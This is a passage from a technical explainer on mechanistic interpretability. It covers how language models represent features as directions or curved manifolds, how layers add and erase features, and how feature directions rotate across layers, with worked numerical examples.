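The researchers tested the helix fit with activation patching in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran an addition prompt with the wrong first number, inserted an activation for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The full activation raised it by up to 8.34. The nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variation and 3.09 for a polynomial in the first number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the original helix doesn't succeed merely because it has many adjustable parts.

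On three other tasks, dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the directions of greatest variation worked better than the helix. Number representations therefore probably have structure that the helix leaves out. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B also had helical representations.

### How Llama 3.1 8B adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by converting them to numbers, not by rotating around a circle of months, as one might expect from a model that has one. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

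They first looked for subspaces where copying activations from another prompt changed the starting month, the interval or the answer as expected. At the last token, they could replace the starting month or the interval with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. After this MLP, they could no longer do so cleanly, but they could replace the answer. The circle of months was present at the month's own token throughout, but a probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22–25. The model therefore does the addition before a circle of answers is available.

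Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a month question usually produced "February". Inserting the result of a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The sum's circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on each circle. Two month questions with the answer "September" gave different sums, 9 and 21, depending on the interval, although 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

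The model does rotate, but on these base-10 circles. On the circle with period 10, 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is 144° once a full turn is subtracted. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes each circle as solving its own small addition problem. The circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

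Rotating by a variable amount requires multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, as in the formula above. Llama's MLPs can do this because each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that write to the base-10 circles. During calendar tasks, roughly 17 of them have one reading that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the interval. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's remaining neurons instead left accuracy at 86%.

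The errors fit this account too. Over intervals of up to two years, the model was always right if the sum was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time if it was larger. Rotation on a circle of months would not produce this difference. When the model answered incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, inserting the activations into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. The model often fails when converting the sum back to a month, a step the study didn't explain.

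The experiments covered only one model and forward intervals, and steering the sum required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. But the result changes how we should read the earlier interventions on the month circle. Those interventions show that the circle supplies the starting month, but the addition may happen elsewhere in another format.

### Why a circle can still be linear

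Chris Olah's definition, published by Anthropic, allows features with several dimensions, so the equation from the previous section needs only a small change:

h(x) = V_1 · f_1(x) + V_2 · f_2(x) + … + V_m · f_m(x) + r(x)

For the months of the year, f_i(x) is the pair (cos, sin), and V_i is a matrix with two columns that maps this pair to a plane in the residual stream. A layer can write a month by adding a vector in this plane, and a later layer can read both coordinates with two dot products. In the published version of their paper, Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

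Olah's scaling requirement limits the shapes a feature can take. Each month on the circle lies along its own ray from the centre. Moving outwards along that ray should strengthen the representation of the month, and switching to another month should require a change of angle. Olah describes such a feature as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, so probes and steering vectors for a particular month still work.

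This definition covers the circles of weekdays and months. It covers the helix only if we treat its line and circles as separate features, because scaling has a different effect on each. Doubling the coordinate along the line turns 17 into 34, but doubling a circle's radius doesn't change the number.

Allowing subspaces also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Every set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if that subspace is the whole residual stream, so a claim about subspaces is informative only when it specifies a small number of dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models activations more generally as sums of points on curved surfaces, or manifolds, each of which lies in a small subspace. The original hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a single ray.

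### What the subspace leaves out

Steering well requires knowing the curve as well as the plane it lies in. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a curve fitted through the average activation for each answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, following the curve moved probability smoothly from one day of the week to the next. Straight-line steering made it jump between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes shifted it to unrelated words.

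Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with curves. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained them on points from a circle and found that each learned feature responded to one arc. Bhalla and colleagues found similar partial features in language models, mixed with redundant features that covered wider regions. Someone inspecting these features one at a time could easily miss the curve.

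It is also unclear whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Olah suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour a continuous feature over a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues reported some evidence of this kind in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day towards the previous one and "very late" moved it towards the next.

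*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Steering a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's prediction of the hour in a sentence about a train by less than 0.02 hours. Steering with a vector of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

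When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations still mostly stayed near the angle of one day instead of filling the gap between them. They moved towards the centre as the wording became less certain, which fits Olah's idea of intensity as scaling quite well. The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues observed also depended on intervening close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's predictions changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.

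On this evidence, the weekdays look more like seven separate directions in one plane, similar to the pentagon of features in the superposition experiments. Their calendar order would then reflect the statistics of text instead of a continuous representation of time. But weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colours or temperatures.

### A code that uses length

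The clearest exception to linearity comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which, unlike transformers, update a single state vector as they read each token. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored each symbol in the same direction wherever it occurred, and used the vector's length to mark the symbol's position. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

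As a simplified example, suppose the network writes the first symbol at full length, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The sequence "b a a" becomes

h = v_b + 0.1 · v_a + 0.01 · v_a = v_b + 0.11 · v_a

The state is still a sum, but scaling a feature changes its meaning. Making "a is second" ten times stronger turns it into "a is first". The feature can't be read linearly either, because a read direction for "a is second" would need a dot product of 1 with 0.1 · v_a and 0 with v_a, which is impossible for parallel vectors. Treating the feature as a larger subspace doesn't help. The network reads the second symbol by outputting the first, receiving it back as input, and subtracting it from the state.

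Csordás and colleagues tried to replace symbols in the stored sequence under three assumptions about how it was encoded. The table shows the share of attempts that produced the intended sequence.

| Size of state vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
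| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. Both linear methods fail in the smallest networks, which is stronger evidence for the onion code. At size 64, probes designed to decode the whole sequence at once also failed, including a non-linear one, while a probe that removed the symbols one by one was almost perfect.

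Larger GRUs had room for a separate subspace for each position. The onion code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since large language models also have to fit many features into a limited residual stream, but they didn't test any transformers. A transformer needs such a code less for a task like this one, because its attention heads can look up earlier tokens directly.

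## How does a layer add a feature to what is already there?

A layer reads the residual stream by taking dot products, applies a non-linear function to the results, and adds the output back as a vector. The new feature can depend on the old ones in a complicated way and still have its own direction. Whether the old features remain easy to read depends on how much the new vector overlaps with theirs, and on which directions later layers use to read them.

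### How an MLP computes "a and b"

Suppose the stream contains two on/off features, a and b, each with strength 0 or 1, and a later layer needs to know whether both are present. One MLP neuron is enough. Its input weights form a vector whose dot product with the stream is a + b, and its bias subtracts 1. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero:

| a | b | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
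| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron multiplies its output vector by the number in the last column, and the MLP adds the product to the stream. If the output vector points in a new direction, a single dot product can now detect "a and b".

No linear formula in a and b can produce that last column. A formula pa + qb + r must equal 0 in the first row, so r = 0. The second and third rows then require p = 0 and q = 0, which makes the fourth row 0 instead of 1. So "a and b" is a non-linear function of the old features, even though the new stream represents it linearly.

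A linear probe trained to classify "a and b" might be as accurate before the neuron writes its output as after, because the rule "a + b is greater than 1.5" already sorts all four cases correctly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has computed "a and b". "Exactly one of a and b" is a better test, because no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b gets all four cases right. An MLP can compute it with two neurons, as ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1), and a linear probe can detect it once the MLP has written the result.

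The output can also encode a fact learned in training. Işık's Stanford lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (2026), give the example of an MLP that checks the stream for "Michael" and "Jordan" and adds a vector for "plays basketball".

Many current models use gated neurons, which take two dot products with the residual stream, pass one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiply the results. A gated neuron can compute "a and b" without a bias, since the product is zero if either dot product is zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a neuron may write something related to but different from what it reads, such as "Dublin" in response to "Ireland".

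Several neurons can also share a feature. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) combines the input weights of such a group to find the direction the group reads, and the output weights to find the direction it writes, which may be different.

Attention heads change a feature's direction when they move it. If a feature has strength α and direction d at position j, a head adds

a_ij · α · (d · W_V · W_O)

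to the stream at position i, leaving normalisation aside. The attention weight a_ij affects only the strength, and the two matrices determine the new direction. A feature such as "France" can therefore have one direction at the word "France" and another at the end of the prompt.

### Features that appear partway through the network

The LRH is a claim about how a model stores a feature at a given location, and it doesn't require the feature to be there from the start. In the prompt with the rule y = 2x + 3, a model might have no representation of "the answer is odd" at layer 3 and a clear direction for it at layer 10. This would be consistent with the hypothesis at layer 10, even if the layers in between computed the feature non-linearly.

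Lee and colleagues describe several studies in which linear features become easier to find with depth. Probing and steering for sentiment both worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Another study covered six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, and got the best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

We would expect the rise if successive layers add features. The later decline is harder to explain, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem, because existing theory predicts linear features only for the last layer.

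### Three features in four dimensions

Take a residual stream with four dimensions that starts at zero. Three layers each write one feature:

- Layer 1 adds 2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) for "a number".
- Layer 2 adds 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) for "odd".
- Layer 3 adds 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) for "about 2x", meaning that the answer is roughly twice the input.

The stream is (2, 0, 0, 0) after layer 1, (2, 1, 0, 0) after layer 2 and (2, 2.8, 2.4, 0) after layer 3. All three write directions have length one, so the strengths are 2, 1 and 3. The first direction is perpendicular to the other two, but the directions for "odd" and "about 2x" have a dot product of 0.6.

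After layer 2, the dot product of the stream with the write direction of "odd" is 1, as it should be. After layer 3, it is 2.8, because "about 2x" contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The vector that layer 2 wrote is still in the sum, unchanged, but someone tracking this dot product across layers might mistakenly conclude that layer 3 made the model more confident that the answer is odd.

As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a later layer can avoid the interference by using a different read direction, here (0, 1, −0.75, 0):

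2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1

This works because the new read direction has a dot product of 1 with the write direction of "odd" and 0 with the other two. For "about 2x", the read direction (0, 0, 1.25, 0) gives the correct strength of 3, while reading with its own write direction gives 3.6.

In general, if the columns of a matrix V are the write directions, then the columns of V(VᵀV)⁻¹ are read directions that remove all the interference. The formula requires that no write direction be a linear combination of the others. This is impossible with more features than dimensions, so some interference remains, and the capacity bounds discussed earlier limit how small it can be.

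When a read direction can avoid interference, doing so makes it pick up more random noise. The read direction (0, 1, −0.75, 0) has length 1.25, so it picks up 25% more noise than a direction of length one would. In general, the length is 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two write directions. For c = 0.95, it would be 3.2.

Training adjusts the input weights of later layers without applying the formula, and it can push them towards a better read direction if interference makes the predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between two layers with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. In the example, the virtual weight between the "about 2x" vector and a neuron that reads "odd" is 0.6 for the original read direction and 0 for the corrected one. Two layers can interact strongly even if many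 others lie between them.

The best direction for reading a feature depends on what else is in the residual stream, so a probe trained after layer 2 may fail after layer 3 even though the vector that layer 2 added hasn't changed. Measurements of how a feature's direction changes with depth need to account for this.

It also means that a probe doesn't show what a layer wrote. Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule for converting probes into vectors to add to the stream gives consistent answers in every coordinate system, unless one first chooses how to measure angles. Steering with a probe's direction can therefore have side effects. In the example, adding 0.64 × (0, 1, −0.75, 0) would raise the strength of "odd" by 1 but also lower the strength of "about 2x" by 0.6. Adding (0, 1, 0, 0) would change only "odd".

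### How normalisation changes the reading

Blocks read a normalised copy of the stream, so the later layer's reading would not be 1. Suppose the model divides by the root mean square of the four numbers. After layer 2, the root mean square is √((4 + 1)/4) = 1.12, so the reading of "odd" is 1/1.12 = 0.89. After layer 3, the root mean square is √((4 + 7.84 + 5.76)/4) = 2.10, so the reading falls by almost half, to 0.48, even though layer 3 did not change the feature itself.

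This matters most for neurons with a threshold. Suppose a neuron is meant to detect "odd and about 2x" and has input weights (0, 1, −1/3, 0). On the unnormalised stream, its weighted input is 2 when both features are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so any threshold between 1 and 2 works. On the normalised stream, the weighted input is 0.95 for both, 0.89 for "odd" alone and 0.55 for "about 2x" alone. A threshold of 0.92 still works, but the gap between both features and "odd" alone has shrunk from 1 to 0.06.

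The problem nearly disappears if something else keeps the stream's length steady. If layer 1 had written "a number" with strength 20 instead of 2, the model would divide the stream by about 10 in every case. The neuron's input would then be about 0.20 for both features and 0.10 for either one alone. Normalisation is close to a fixed rescaling when the stream's length barely changes between inputs, but it introduces significant non-linearity when the length varies a lot.

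*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that normalisation may encourage models to learn to store features as directions, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction. Rescaling also preserves the sign of a reading, so a model that wrote "odd" as +1 and "even" as −1 could still distinguish them after any amount of shrinking, provided it removed the interference first.

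In real models, the residual stream grows with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the stream, the vectors each layer added stayed about the same size through the first half of the network, became much smaller around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Later layers could offset the stream's growth with larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

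### Erasing a feature

To erase "odd" from (2, 2.8, 2.4, 0), a layer has to compute the feature's strength, which is 1, and add −1 × (0, 1, 0, 0). This leaves (2, 1.8, 2.4, 0), which is what the stream would have been if layer 2 had written nothing.

To erase a feature, a layer needs the correct read direction as well as the correct write direction. If the layer measured "odd" with (0, 1, 0, 0), it would get 2.8 and subtract too much. The stream would become (2, 0, 2.4, 0), and a later layer with the correct read direction would measure "odd" as −1.8.

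Elhage and colleagues suggested that models might erase features to free up space in the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. In small models, they found neurons whose output weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights. Some attention heads also seemed to erase information, attending mainly to their own position and writing back the negative of part of what they read. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these neurons and heads might delete information only in certain contexts.

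Researchers later measured erasure directly in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer across 300 prompts. Nearly all of it was still in the residual stream after the second layer, but almost none remained after the third layer's attention block. Six heads in that block had together added about −0.9 times the original vector.

To test whether the six heads were reacting to the first head's output, the researchers subtracted that output only from the information the third-layer heads copied. Most of the erasure stopped, which is good evidence that the later heads remove what the earlier one wrote. The researchers didn't establish what the first head does, although it seems to carry information about position, and they didn't test whether later layers reuse the space.

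Erasure can mislead anyone who studies the terms of the sum one at a time. A common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as the component's effect on the next token. On four prompts chosen to expose the problem, the first head appeared by this measure to help predict the right token. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change its measured effect, and later heads were cancelling most of its apparent contribution.

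It is less clear how much erasure happens in large models. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vector each layer adds and the stream it is added to. They interpreted a value near zero as writing something new, a negative value as erasure, and a positive value as strengthening existing features. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was mostly negative in the first half, apart from the earliest layers, and turned positive around the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same order in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the switch coming between 43% and 75% of the way through, depending on the model and the task.

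Gerstner and Schütze found the opposite order. They calculated the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights in 12 models. A positive cosine means the neuron tends to amplify what it reads, and a negative one means it tends to remove it. In all 12 models, the median was positive in the early and middle layers and negative near the end.

Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things. The weight-based method leaves out attention and counts every neuron equally, however rarely it is active. The other method is applied to a whole layer on actual prompts, where a few large components may dominate the stream. Many neurons in a late layer could each remove a small feature while the layer as a whole reinforces a large one.

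Neither method identifies individual features. In the worked example, the vector from layer 3 has a cosine of 0.27 with the stream before it. Csordás and colleagues' method would count this as strengthening, though layer 3 wrote only a new feature. They acknowledge that their interpretation assumes perpendicular features, and that a layer that erases one feature while writing another may look as if it is only erasing. The experiment on gelu-4l is more convincing, but it covers one head in a small model.

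### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this is true only in a sense that isn't useful.

When a researcher adds a steering vector v to the residual stream partway through the model, all the later terms in the sum can change. The blocks that write those terms respond non-linearly to their input, so the late stream may not equal the old sum plus v, or even the old sum plus a simple function of v.

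If we ignore normalisation and add a vector v for "odd" when "about 2x" is already present, the neuron that detects "odd and about 2x" becomes active and writes a third feature. When "about 2x" is absent, v has no further effect, so we can't predict the final stream from v alone.

Hewitt adds that we learn little about residual connections in particular from the sum. In a network without them, each layer's activation is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 for the latest and 0 for the others, so by that standard every neural network would be linear.

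He also rejects the idea that blocks read and write linearly, since starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make an MLP as a whole any more linear. This is a fair point about the whole block, but each neuron still depends on the stream only through one dot product, or two if it is gated.

His argument about writing applies less widely because it assumes that the model normalises an MLP's output before adding it. The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues studied normalise the input instead, so each MLP adds exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors.

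Researchers can make a transformer linear for one input by freezing its attention weights, gates and normalisation factors at the values they take on that input. They have done this with Qwen 3 14B and reproduced its output. But the linear map changes with the input, so this doesn't answer the objection.

The size of the problem seems to depend on depth. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Those outputs often changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, though skipping a layer in the second half still affected the prediction. Adding a vector late may therefore be closer to simple addition than adding it early. This evidence is indirect, because skipping a layer removes a vector that the model normally produces, whereas a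 steering vector may be larger or point in an unusual direction.

Hewitt objects to citing the transformer architecture as a reason to trust steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, because only experiments can show whether these methods work. He says his argument isn't about the linear representation hypothesis. A model could store every feature as a direction at every layer and still respond unpredictably to steering. He accepts that additive interventions often work, and suggests that residual connections may make functions that use additive information easier to learn.

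### The invariant subspace theorem

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture requires any feature communicated through a linear interface to occupy the same subspace in every context. They call this result the "invariant subspace necessity" theorem.

The theorem assumes the standard architecture, with additive updates to the stream, the same weights at every position, and linear maps in the unembedding and in the part of attention that copies information (W_V and W_O). It applies only to "communicable" features. A feature is communicable if different contexts can share the same value of it and a fixed weighted sum of the interface's outputs gives that value in every context. For example, the sum would have to give the same value for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

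The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of a linear map's outputs is a dot product with its input. There is therefore a vector w such that w · h(c) is the feature's value in any context c, where h(c) is the stream. If two contexts have the same value, their streams have equal dot products with w, so the difference between the streams is perpendicular to w. We can then split each stream into a part that produces the feature's value and a part perpendicular to w. Across all contexts, the parts that produce the value span the invariant subspace.

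The theorem assumes that one fixed linear reading works in every context and concludes that the information lies along a fixed direction, so most of the conclusion is already in the definition. It doesn't show that "odd", or any other feature, can be read this way. Hewitt's objection also still stands, because the theorem doesn't predict how later layers will respond to an added vector.

The theorem also concerns how a feature is read, not how a layer writes it. The split is not unique, although Saurez and colleagues describe it that way, because one can add any vector perpendicular to w to the first part and subtract it from the second. Keeping only the part that lies along w removes this freedom. In the worked example with w = (0, 1, −0.75, 0), that part is (0, 0.64, −0.48, 0). No layer wrote this vector, and steering with it would disturb "about 2x", as shown above. In Garg and colleagues'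 terms, the theorem is about linear access and leaves open whether the feature has a linear representation.

The paper's experiments provide some independent support for the idea that a word and an indirect description of it often share a direction. Saurez and colleagues used the vectors for class names, such as "mammal" or "bird", as read directions for sentences that didn't contain those names. In Llama 3 8B, this classified animals into six groups with 84% accuracy and emotional sentences into six emotions with 52%, without any training. These figures are probably somewhat inflated because they come from the best-performing attention head for each task.

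#### Normalisation

Attention heads and the unembedding matrix receive a normalised copy of the stream, so they aren't strictly linear maps on the stream. Saurez and colleagues address this in a separate proposition. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are linear operations, and dividing by the standard deviation σ changes only the vector's length. Normalisation therefore always maps a feature direction d to the same new direction, provided that the entries of d aren't all equal, and changes the feature's strength from α to α/σ.

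So the feature's direction stays the same, but its normalised reading can change even when its strength does not. In the worked example, a strength of 1 gave a normalised reading of 0.89 after layer 2 and 0.48 after layer 3. The reading can also differ between two contexts at the same layer. The theorem's definition requires equal values to give equal readings, and after normalisation this holds only if σ is also equal, or if only the sign of the reading matters.

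How much models rely on this non-linearity is uncertain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing layer normalisation from trained transformers by fine-tuning them. This shows that a transformer can work without it, but the original models may still have relied on it, because fine-tuning also changes the other weights.

#### MLPs and attention scores

MLPs are a more serious exception. Each neuron starts with a dot product, but several neurons together can compute a feature that no single dot product can. For example, an MLP can use two neurons to compute "exactly one of a and b" from a stream that contains only a and b. If only MLPs use a feature, the theorem gives no reason to expect the stream to represent it linearly.

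Saurez and colleagues demonstrated this by training a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96), with an MLP in place of the unembedding matrix. The MLP got about 95% of the answers right. A linear probe trained on the same activations got only about 20%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing, so it recovered only part of the information in the activations. In some runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A non-linear readout therefore allows non-linear representations but doesn't require them.

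In an ordinary language model, the unembedding matrix requires a linear format only at the end, and attention heads require it only for the features they copy. Neither requirement applies to a feature that one MLP writes for another to use at the same position.

The theorem also doesn't cover attention scores, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge. A score depends on the residual stream through both the query and the key. For any one query, the head reads the other positions along a single direction, but that direction changes with the query. A feature that affects where a head attends therefore needn't have one read direction that works in every context.

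## Does a feature keep its direction from layer to layer?

Some features keep their direction from layer to layer, but many don't. Features for a single word often keep nearly the same direction from one layer to the next, but the direction for a broader concept, such as credibility or urgency, can turn by 70° or more over a stretch of layers. Many features are easiest to read in the middle of the network, although the main mathematical arguments for linear features apply only to the last layer.

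### Persistence, rotation and re-creation

Suppose layer 5 adds (1, 0) to the residual stream when the answer to a number prompt is odd, and nothing when it is even. If we subtract the average activation for even answers from the average for odd ones, we get (1, 0) as the direction of "odd". The direction one layer later depends on what layer 6 adds when the answer is odd:

| Case | Layer 6 adds | New difference of averages | Cosine with the old direction | Reading along the old direction |
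|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction persists | nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The direction rotates | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 1 |
| The feature is re-created | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

In the rotation case, layer 6 adds another vector that accompanies oddness, such as one that raises the scores of odd numerals. The original vector is still there, so a probe trained on layer 5 still works. In the re-creation case, layer 6 erases the original vector and writes oddness in a new direction, so the old probe fails. Both cases can produce a low cosine, but you can distinguish them by applying the old probe to the new layer. Attention heads can also re-create a feature at another token's position, usually in a different direction.

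Because the stream is a sum, the difference between the odd and even averages is also a sum, with one term for each block. A feature that is equally common among odd and even answers cancels out. So if the difference rotates, later blocks must have written something that differs between the two groups. A trained probe can also rotate because of interference from unrelated features, as in the earlier example with "odd" and "about 2x".

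### One dictionary for all layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different layers learn different dictionaries, which makes their features hard to compare. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating the vector from each layer as a separate example. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

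A feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed between tokens. To measure this, the researchers treated a feature's activations as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. For example, if a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with equal strength, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. If a feature were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 for a single token, the variance for that token would be 4.

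The experiments covered eight models, the largest of which was Llama 3.2 3B. Over many tokens, the variance in the layer at which a typical feature was active was 54–88% of the variance for all features pooled together. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of that feature's variance over many tokens. The same direction can therefore appear at many depths, but it rarely stays active through many layers for one token.

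A feature can disappear from the SAE's output without the model erasing it. The SAE represents each vector with only its 32 strongest features, so a feature that stays in the stream can drop out of the list when later layers add stronger ones. A feature whose direction rotates slowly might also pass from one dictionary entry to the next, with each entry covering part of the rotation. Lawson and colleagues found that the streams of neighbouring layers were fairly similar overall, and more so in larger models.

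They also used a method called the tuned lens to test whether all the features might be changing coordinates together. For each layer, it learns a linear map (plus a constant shift) that translates the stream into the last layer's format. If the features were only changing coordinates together, they should have stayed active over more layers after translation. They did so modestly for single tokens, but over many tokens the variance share fell to about 37–41%. One possible reason is that the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it needn't preserve features that have little effect on it.

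The results for the larger models are less certain because the SAE fitted them less well. It left about 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, compared with 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Matching features between neighbouring layers

Another approach is to keep a separate dictionary for each layer and look for similar directions in them. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per dictionary. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they found the most similar write direction in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They interpreted the matches as follows:

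- A feature that matches only the earlier stream has probably been carried over.
- A feature that matches both the earlier stream and a block's output has probably been processed by that block.
- A feature that matches only a block's output is probably new.
- A feature with no good match has an unexplained origin.

The researchers then checked which of the matched features were active together on web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. In layers 0–5, many features had no active match. The proportions were fairly stable in layers 6–15. From layer 16 on, more features came from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18, fewer came from the MLP alone. So late layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to add fewer new features, which fits the finding that late layers of Llama 3.1 70B tend to reinforce what is already in the stream.

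Laptev and colleagues tested whether the matches were causal by removing a matched earlier feature from the activations and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This is good evidence that a later feature often depends on the earlier feature it resembles.

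A feature's direction can change little between neighbouring layers but a lot over many layers. If the cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.9 at every step and each change is perpendicular to all the earlier directions, the cosine between the first and last directions after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Laptev and colleagues linked matches between nearby layers into longer chains because features change too much for direct matching between distant layers to work well.

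Two features with similar directions could also have different meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated explanations of matched features and found an average similarity of 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions, but only 0.157 for pairs with weakly similar directions. The pairs with very similar directions were overwhelmingly features for single words, especially names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". So the best evidence that features keep their direction comes from features that need little computation, because the word is already in the input.

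### Following a concept through the network

No single word marks a concept such as credibility. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven such concepts through 35 models using pairs of sentences that differ in the concept. To score how well each layer separated the two groups of sentences, Henry divided the distance between their average activations by a measure of the spread within each group.

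The score often had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the score for temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. The model might be re-creating the feature, or the peaks might reflect different cues, such as the word "before" at layer 4 and the order of the events at layer 12. For each concept, Henry divided the network into regions around each peak, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept. This average depends on the detection settings, which included peaks as small as 0.5% of the highest score.

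*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how far each concept's direction turned within each region, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of a region was 0.285, an angle of about 73°. The cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs. The average was 0.103 for GPT-2 and 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the least rotation.

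Sampling error is unlikely to explain such low values. When Henry estimated a direction twice from separate halves of the data, the two estimates typically had a cosine of 0.970. However, this check used the layer with the highest separation, and the direction at the start of a region is harder to estimate. The average also depends on where the regions begin and end, since a direction can rotate more over a longer region. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends less on these boundaries, and it corresponded to an average cosine of 0.62.

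Henry also examined whether the direction settles at the end of a region. Where the next layer was available, the average cosine across the boundary was 0.828. In 341 of 493 comparisons, removing the direction just after a region reduced the final separation more than removing it at the peak. But removing it just after a region was no more effective than removing it at other layers of similar depth, with a larger reduction in only 263 of 493 comparisons. The advantage over the peak therefore seems to come from depth rather than from the direction settling at the end of the region.

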